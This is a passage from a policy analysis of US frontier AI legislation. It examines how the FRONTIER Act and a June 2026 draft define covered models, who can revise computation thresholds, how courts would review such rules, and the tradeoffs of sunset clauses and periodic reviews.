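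That is hardly a delegation in legal terms, because Congress can pass a new definition whenever it likes. The procedure gives Congress a finished text from the department that tests the models. But the bill sets no deadline for a vote, so a committee could ignore the proposal for years.

In the EU, a new definition takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas under this bill it would fail unless Congress approved it. Congress could not copy the EU procedure, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot overturn an executive decision by itself. It could instead let a new definition take effect after a waiting period unless Congress enacted a law to stop it, or keep the approval requirement and guarantee a vote within, say, 60 days. Requiring congressional approval is easier to defend here than in a law that only made developers notify a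 regulator, because a company covered by the new definition could not release its product without going through the programme.

### A threshold that can only rise

In the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives, section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the computation threshold and the revenue and spending figures for the larger tiers of developer. It does not let the Under Secretary lower them, use a different measure, or change the three conditions for a foundation model.

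Raising a threshold can be sensible. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless models will pass 10^26 operations, and an official could release their developers from duties that no longer serve a purpose. But the same power cannot bring in a dangerous model trained below the threshold. Suppose the Under Secretary doubled the figure to 2 × 10^26, and three developers had trained these models:

| Model | Operations | Covered at 10^26? | Covered at 2 × 10^26? |
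|---|---|---|---|
| Weak homework tutor | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Model that can attack a power grid | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Equally dangerous model, trained more efficiently | 6 × 10^25 | No | No |

The increase correctly releases the tutor, but it also releases a dangerous model. The efficient model stays outside the law whatever the official does.

The bill's criteria for setting thresholds fit badly with this restriction. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. When algorithms improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Yet the periodic review only has to determine whether an increase is warranted. An official who thought 10^26 had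 become too high could say so publicly but could not lower it, and probably could not even reverse an earlier increase that had proved to be a mistake.

The sponsors may have wanted to protect small companies, because imposing duties on a new company without a vote is more intrusive than releasing a company from them. The July draft of SB 53 reflected a similar concern, but it required the Attorney General to warn the legislature about dangerous developers outside the definition. Adding that duty to section 3(f) would create very little burden.

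### How long an increase could take

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years. If the facts changed just after one review, the next could be 24 months away. The official would then have to make a regulation through the usual federal procedure of publishing a proposal, inviting comments, answering them and issuing a final text. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts this at anywhere from several months to several years. Under the bill, the new threshold could take effect no earlier than 180 days, or about six months, after final publication. If the rulemaking took a year, the total would be:

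24 + 12 + 6 = 42 months

On this timetable, a change that took effect in December 2026 would have responded to events in June 2023, four months before President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

This timetable is a bad case. Two years is the longest permitted gap between reviews, so the Under Secretary could start at once and finish in about 18 months. But White House review of economically significant regulations typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some of the usual steps for "good cause", as the Department of Commerce did in October 2023 when it waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. That exception probably would not remove the 180-day wait, which the bill imposes separately.

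Because section 3(f) only allows the Under Secretary to raise thresholds, the six-month delay mostly costs money, as the tutor's developer must keep complying for longer than necessary. A waiting period normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold only removes duties. If Congress let the Under Secretary lower thresholds too, companies would need that time, but a dangerous model could escape the rules in the meantime. An EU-style power to designate individual models would let regulators apply the rules to such a model during the wait.

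### What happened to the supercomputer limits

The old US export controls on supercomputers show that the power to revise a number helps a regulator only while the number measures something useful. The Clinton administration kept the rule going by changing the limit on speed, which it did to protect the American computer industry's competitiveness. Another change would not have helped once speed stopped being a useful measure. A limit on each machine's speed does little, for example, if a buyer can link a hundred machines that are all just below it.

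Section 3(f) would have helped with the earlier problem of ordinary products crossing the threshold. It would not help if computation during use came to matter far more than training, because the Under Secretary could only adjust a figure for training. The European Commission could respond somewhat better because it can add benchmarks. Executive Order 14110 gave the widest power. It let the Department of Commerce define and regularly update "the set of technical conditions" for the order's reporting duties, and those conditions could have included a different measure altogether.

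### What US courts will accept

A wide power is no use if a court strikes down the regulation made under it. Three doctrines of federal law limit federal agencies such as Commerce, while a state official's powers depend mainly on state law.

For decades, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

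For example, a federal statute told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would probably choose the better of the two readings itself, unless it found that Congress had given the department authority to define the term.

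The statute had authorised standards and tests but had not expressly directed the department to define "small electric motor". If a frontier AI law leaves the same gap, a developer can argue that the agency has misread Congress's definition. If the law directs the agency to define "frontier model", the developer has to show that the agency exceeded that power or used it badly. An express power is therefore safer, but it has to be wide enough, since a power to update a computation figure might not let the agency consider anything else.

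The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Courts will not read a statute as giving an agency authority over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in 2022, when it struck down a federal rule on power plants' carbon dioxide emissions. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a licensing law that lets an agency update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a computation threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a newly invented kind of AI that needs little computation. A sceptical court could hold that the phrase "technical conditions" was too general to clearly authorise so large a change.

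Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its legislative power. In practice, Congress has only had to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground just twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. The Court declined to adopt a stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025, upholding a telecommunications funding scheme 6–3.

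These cases give a drafter two slightly conflicting aims. The power should be broad enough to cover developments Congress did not foresee, but specific enough that a judge can see Congress meant to grant it. Section 3(f) does well on the second aim because it grants the power expressly, states a purpose and lists factors, but it permits too little. A better clause could read: "The Under Secretary may by regulation raise or lower the quantity of computing power in this definition, or replace it with another measure, including a measure of capability, so that the definition covers models that present catastrophic risk, however their developers built them." An agency that later added a capability test could cite those words as its authority.

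### Letting the testing methods change instead

Legislators can also keep the definition fixed and delegate the choice of inspection methods. The FRONTIER Act does this with independent verification organisations, the licensed bodies that assess the very large developers. An organisation applying for a licence must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and explain how it will keep them up to date as the technology and the companies change. The Under Secretary grants a licence only if every part of the plan is adequate.

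These methods serve a standard set in the statute, which requires a developer's precautions to be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can turn this very general standard into tests for a language model one year and for a robot controller the next, without Congress having to amend the law.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if "evolution of technology renders the [verifier's] methods obsolete". A verifier that kept using text questions to judge systems that act through machines could therefore lose its licence and its business. It could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. An exception, which gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, applies if the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer had failed to carry it out.

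However, if every verifier relied on a similar method and it stopped working, the Under Secretary would have to revoke all their licences at once, leaving the largest developers with nobody to assess them. Giving verifiers time to replace the method would be more practical. The arrangement also needs an official who can recognise an obsolete test, and the bill allows panels of outside experts to advise on licences.

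Verifiers could also have commercial reasons to be lenient. Very few developers are in the very large tier, so losing one client could ruin a verifier. The bill addresses this with rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure.

None of this changes which developers the law covers. The laboratory that spent $2 billion on a system without a data set would never need a verifier, no matter how up to date verifiers' methods were.

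### Flexibility, and who pays for it

Agencies can usually change rules faster than legislatures and build more expertise. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any effective framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". A year later he signed SB 53, whose definitions only the legislature can change.

There are respectable reasons for that choice. Voters can remove the legislators who decide which companies face penalties, but not an Under Secretary. A statute is also harder to challenge in court than a regulation. And an agency that can completely redefine the regulated class is making much of the policy itself.

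Companies also need notice of changes because they plan large training runs well in advance. A developer could design a run to comply with one definition, only for another to apply before the run finishes. Section 3(f) deals with this by applying new thresholds only to duties that arise after the change takes effect. The criteria in the July draft of SB 53 would also help, because they would let a developer work out where it stands under the definition before training.

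Another risk is capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. A developer just above a threshold may save millions if the threshold rises, while each member of the public has little reason to follow the rulemaking. Biometric Update reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has repeatedly warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. A power that can only raise thresholds makes this risk worse, since officials can use it only to release companies from the rules.

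Keeping the decision in the legislature does not remove the problem. Opponents of SB 53 persuaded legislators to drop the Attorney General's power, and in the EU, national governments sought a higher threshold to benefit local firms. Publication requirements probably help more than moving the decision from one body to another. Section 3(f) already requires the Under Secretary to publish the basis for each review. Congress could also give outside researchers the right to petition for a lower threshold and set a deadline for responding to petitions.

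The procedure should also depend on the obligations that coverage brings. An agency could reasonably raise or lower the threshold for notification and basic testing by itself, because a mistake would place little burden on a developer. If coverage brings a licence requirement or a ban on deployment, legislators have a stronger claim to approve the change, or at least to have time to stop it. A single dangerous model needs a faster decision than either procedure allows, and its developer should have the right to ask for reassessment.

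## Writing narrow rules that expire

An agency with the power to update a definition may use it slowly, or only in one direction. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had earlier tried a simpler approach in their June 2026 draft, under which most of the rules on frontier AI would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. Lawyers call this a sunset clause. A drafter who relies on one accepts that the definition will become outdated, describes today's technology as precisely as possible, and leaves later technology for a future law to address.

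### The case for narrow scope

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends SB 53 along these lines. A developer can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and few companies pass both. Developers must disclose information and report incidents, but they do not need approval before release. Researchers do not yet agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model, and the reports should give legislators the facts they need to write a better law later.

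This argument combines two kinds of narrowness, since SB 53 covers few developers and requires fairly little of them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same computation threshold but makes federal testing a condition of deployment. A mistake in the definition would harm a company much more under that bill, so supporting SB 53 does not imply supporting every law with a narrow scope.

Reason Foundation also expects the threshold to drift away from the capability it was meant to capture. It puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months, which means that a developer needs half as much computation for the same result after each such period. Over three years the saving would be:

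2^(36 ÷ 16) ≈ 4.8

A model that took 10^26 operations at the start would need only about 2.1 × 10^25 at the end. The law would not cover it, but would still cover older models that were no more capable. The commentary does not propose an expiry date. It expresses hope that California will keep updating the definition, but doubt that the department that recommends changes can persuade the legislature to make them.

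A sunset clause would force the legislature to decide whether to renew a rule, because the rule would otherwise lapse. Ohm relied on outdated laws to bring the legislature back to a subject, but without an expiry date, an outdated law can stay in force for decades if nobody finds the time to replace it.

### Are temporary rules easier to pass?

Legislators may accept a rule for three years that they would reject if it were permanent. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the June draft's three-year limit, along with its transparency and audit duties, as an attempt to make preempting state AI laws politically workable.

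The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, Saxena reports, none of the resulting bills had reached the House floor, and Representative Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

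SB 53 offers some evidence that narrowing a bill's scope helps it pass, but it has no end date, so it doesn't show whether expiry helps. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, which would have imposed broader duties. Legislators had also softened SB 53 in other ways, so the narrower scope may not explain why it passed.

### What legislators learn from a temporary law

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared temporary laws in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. A sunset clause only has to end a rule on a set date. Legislators write an experimental law to learn from it, so they apply it to a limited group or area for a limited time and plan to evaluate it before deciding whether to extend it. The law professor Jacob Gersen has argued that temporary laws in general let a legislature gather information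 before it commits itself.

A narrow frontier law resembles an experiment in some ways, since it covers few developers and requires them to report. But it has no comparison group, because every leading developer has to comply. If no catastrophe happened in three years, nobody could tell whether the law had prevented one. Regulators could still learn smaller things, such as whether audits found faults that the companies had missed, or whether a dangerous model appeared that the definition didn't cover.

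American legislators have treated expiring laws in different ways. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, after ten years. In Texas, a standing commission has reviewed state agencies before their expiry dates since 1977, and the legislature has kept most of them, often with changes. Famous cases like the two federal ones don't show how often expiring laws are renewed in general, because legislators fight harder over them than they would over a technical definition. The Texas model is closer to what a frontier law needs, because someone has to study each agency before the vote.

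### What would have expired in the June 2026 draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) contains several expiry provisions, all set for three years after enactment.

| Provision | After three years |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports (section 111) | Lapse unless Congress renews them |
| The Department of Commerce's power to make rules under section 111 | Lapses, except for minor corrections |
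| Audits by licensed verifiers (section 112) | Lapse unless Congress renews them |
| Limits on state laws about developing AI models (section 121) | Lapse unless Congress renews them |
| The legal basis of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (section 102) | Ends |
| Protection of whistleblowers (section 113) | Continues |

The official summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions an expiry only for the limits on state law. A reader who relied on it would think the developers' duties were permanent.

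The duties would have had much less than three years to work. Suppose the draft had become law on 1 January 2027:

- CAISI would have had until the end of June 2027 to set up a way of reporting incidents.
- Large developers would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire a verifier.
- The director of CAISI would have owed Congress advice on the definitions by the same day, and again each year.
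- The rules would have ended on 1 January 2030, when the third set of advice was due.

Congress would therefore have had two scheduled reports. The first would have arrived just as the main duties began, and only the second could have drawn on a year of audits. The draft did not require either report to cover whether the law should be renewed. It also limited the advice on definitions to "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It omitted "foundation model", as California's list does, so nobody had to reconsider the broad-data condition before the vote on renewal.

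A longer term would give Congress more evidence but keep an outdated definition in force longer. A drafter can partly avoid this tradeoff by starting the three-year term on the day the main duties begin.

### The day after

On 2 January 2030, a large developer could have taken down its safety framework and dismissed its verifier. It would no longer have had to report to the federal government if it lost control of a model. The Attorney General could probably still have sued over earlier violations, because a general federal statute preserves penalties under a temporary law unless that law provides otherwise.

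State laws would have come back, because federal preemption normally stops a state law from operating without repealing it. California, New York and Illinois could have enforced their frontier laws again unless they had repealed them. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would also have displaced a California law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. Developers would have gone overnight from one set of rules on development to several, and residents of the three states would have had more protection than everybody else.

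Expiry also has smaller consequences that are easier to overlook. The draft required developers and verifiers to keep each audit report for at least five years, but that duty was part of section 112, so it would have lapsed about two years after the first audits, before any report was five years old. The same section gave verifiers immunity from most lawsuits, and the text did not settle whether that immunity would still cover audits they had already completed, so a cautious verifier might have refused work in the final year.

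The whistleblower protection would have remained, but it would have covered fewer reports. It applied to employees who reported violations of federal law on AI, and the most relevant federal duties would have ended.

A drafter can fix these problems with a short clause saying that record-keeping, confidentiality and immunity continue for anything done while the law was in force. The separate expiry provisions need more attention, because Congress could renew some parts of the law and not others. If it renewed the reporting duties in section 111 but forgot CAISI, developers would have to send their reports to the director of a centre with no legal basis. If it renewed the limits on state law but let the federal duties lapse, frontier development would be subject to neither the federal duties nor the state laws that the limits block. The limits should therefore end automatically whenever the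 duties do.

### No expiry in the FRONTIER Act

The safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act in July without their three-year limits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as part of the same wider framework, but the bill's text sets no end date for the developers' duties or the limits on state law. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists none either.

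The change makes protection more secure but also makes the definition's faults more permanent. Under the June draft, Congress would have had to revisit the broad-data condition around 2030 if it wanted the duties to continue. The July bill never requires Congress to do so, and the official who reviews the thresholds cannot change that condition.

Expiry survives only for the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders against dangerous models. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 more only by making a new written finding on the facts at that time. To keep a model suspended for a full year, the Secretary would have to make at least four findings, because a provisional order and three final periods add up to only 315 days:

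45 + 3 × 90 = 315

The Secretary must also lift an order early if the developer meets its stated conditions or the danger has passed. These limits suit an order against one company because a mistake is expensive and the facts can change within weeks.

### How much could change in three years?

Several estimates from 2026 suggest that AI models' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, doubles about every four months. If *d* is the doubling time in months, the growth over three years is:

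growth = 2^(36 ÷ *d*)

With *d* = 4, the horizon doubles nine times, growing by a factor of 512. If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the law passed, their successors could do 512-hour tasks, or about 13 working weeks of work, when it expired.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 4,096 | About two working years |
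| 4 months | 9 | 512 | About 13 working weeks |
| 6 months | 6 | 64 | About a week and a half |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 | One working day |

This is an illustration of how fast a definition could age, not a forecast. The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time, as the table shows, and researchers have measured the four-month rate over a much shorter period than nine doublings would take. The measurements are also weakest for long tasks, which matter most here, because METR has few tasks that take a person more than a day. Finally, a longer horizon in software work does not correspond to a specific level of danger, since a model could become 512 times better by this measure and still be unable to help with a biological weapon.

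Even the slower rows are a problem for drafters, because a definition starts to age when it is written, not when Congress passes it. The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023. If a three-year law using it passed in January 2027, the threshold would be more than six years old when the law expired.

### If Congress cannot agree

Deadlock is the most serious risk of an expiry date. Frontier rules could lapse because of a quarrel about something else, as happened to the law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Congress passed that law in 2015 with an end date in 2025, and it lapsed for several weeks that autumn during a government shutdown. In June 2026 it was again due to expire within months, and ArcaMax reports that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were among the things holding up a long-term renewal. The June AI draft, which had an expiry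 date of its own, would have extended the cyber law to 2035.

The June draft gave both sides a reason to negotiate. If Congress had done nothing, companies would have lost their protection from differing state rules, and supporters of regulation would have lost the federal duties. Each side could have tried to renew only the part it liked, though, which weakened the incentive. Under the FRONTIER Act, both parts stay in place if Congress does nothing, so whichever side prefers the existing terms can refuse to negotiate.

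The expiration date also matters, because a three-year law enacted in mid-January 2028 would expire in mid-January 2031, less than two weeks after a new Congress had taken its seats. A fixed date in the autumn of a year without a federal election would give members more time. Congress could also allow one automatic six-month extension if a renewal bill had passed one chamber.

### Waiting for the deadline

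Companies might delay compliance until the law expired. Under the June draft, this would have been risky because a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A large developer that never published a framework could have faced about $730 million in penalties over the two years that duty applied. A company also could not easily stop training frontier models for three years while its competitors continued.

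Delay by other people is a bigger concern. The Department of Commerce would have needed time to write rules on audits, and a lawsuit could have used up much of the remaining time. A verifier would have had to hire experts and obtain a licence for a business with perhaps two years of guaranteed customers, so few firms might have tried. The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives allows more time. Its duty to hire a verifier starts no earlier than one year after the government has licensed one that can take on the work, and an official auditor would report to Congress every year on whether enough verifiers exist.

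Permanent rules therefore make the most sense where compliance depends on a new profession or expensive equipment. Expiry does less damage to a reporting duty, because a company can meet it with its existing staff.

### Renewal by habit

Congress may also renew a temporary law repeatedly without reviewing it. A renewal can be one line in a long spending bill, changing only the year the law expires. The definition would then become outdated just as it would in a permanent law, and companies would also face the uncertainty of a deadline.

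Legislators can make an unexamined renewal less likely by ordering a review in advance. The review could start a year before expiry and answer a few set questions:

1. Which models did the law cover, and did tests find any of them dangerous?
2. Did a dangerous model appear that the law did not cover, and which phrase excluded it?
3. Did the reports and audits reveal anything that officials or the public did not already know?
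4. What wording would the reviewers use if they were writing the definition today?

The third question addresses Reason Foundation's concern that large developers in California will file a summary of their risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that these filings will become a formality. If reviewers found this had happened, Congress could drop the requirement and keep the rest.

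One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later Congress could disregard any review. But members who already had a redrafted definition would find it harder to claim they had no time to improve the old one.

### A new kind of system in the first year

An expiry date also does not address a danger that appears early. If a new kind of dangerous system were equally likely to appear at any point in the three years, the average wait until expiry would be 18 months. If it appeared in the first month, the wait would be almost three years, unless Congress acted sooner.

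The June draft would have made this gap worse, because its limits on the states were broader than its duties on developers. The duties applied only to frontier models, which by definition needed a broad data set. The limits applied to the development of "any artificial intelligence model", which the draft defined as parameter values that a machine learning process had calculated from training data. An agent that learned only in simulation might have met this wider definition without a broad data set, if its recorded attempts counted as training data. No federal safety rules would then have governed its development, and no state could have written AI-specific ones until the law expired.

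A program found by automated search would have fallen outside both definitions because it has no such parameters. States could therefore have regulated its development, although the drafters almost certainly did not mean to leave them that one technique.

A narrow law is therefore much safer if it leaves other legislatures free to act. If a federal law must limit the states, it should do so only for the developers and models that the federal duties cover. An official should also be able to designate a single dangerous model in the meantime.

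### Dates, events and reviews

Legislators can also tie the end of a rule to an event, or require a review and set no end date at all.

| Design | Example | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The three-year limits in the June draft | The rule ends | The date may fall too early or too late |
| Event | An emergency order that must end when its stated conditions are met | The rule continues, unless it also has an end date, as these orders do | People dispute whether the event has happened |
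| Review without expiry | The FRONTIER Act's review of thresholds every two years | The rule continues unchanged | Officials can review and change nothing |

In theory, an event is a better trigger for expiry than a fixed date, because a definition becomes outdated when technology changes. A law could, for example, end its definition one year after CAISI finds a broadly capable model that was trained without a broad data set. But CAISI would have to learn of a model that the law did not cover, and the developer would have no reason to report it. Companies would also challenge the finding in court, as they would any test score that started or ended a duty. An event works better as a trigger for an early review or a vote, because a mistaken finding would then only take up some of legislators' time.

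Reviewing a rule without setting an expiry date keeps its protection in place, which matters most for duties to secure models and report incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives uses such reviews throughout the FRONTIER Act, including yearly reviews of the rules on safety frameworks and of the thresholds. The value of a review depends on what the reviewer may change afterwards, and the reviewer may not change any of the three conditions in the definition of a foundation model.

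A fixed expiry date does not have to apply to the whole law. Limits on state laws are a good candidate for one because states can regulate once the limits lapse. Incident reporting is a poor candidate because nothing would replace the requirement outside the few states with their own laws.

A drafter can write the replacement for the definition itself in advance. The statute could use the narrow definition for three years and then, unless Congress had passed a new definition, switch to a broader test, such as $1 billion of spending over 36 months on work intended to produce broadly capable AI. If Congress deadlocked, coverage would widen instead of ending. Companies that disliked the broader test would have three years to help Congress write a better one.
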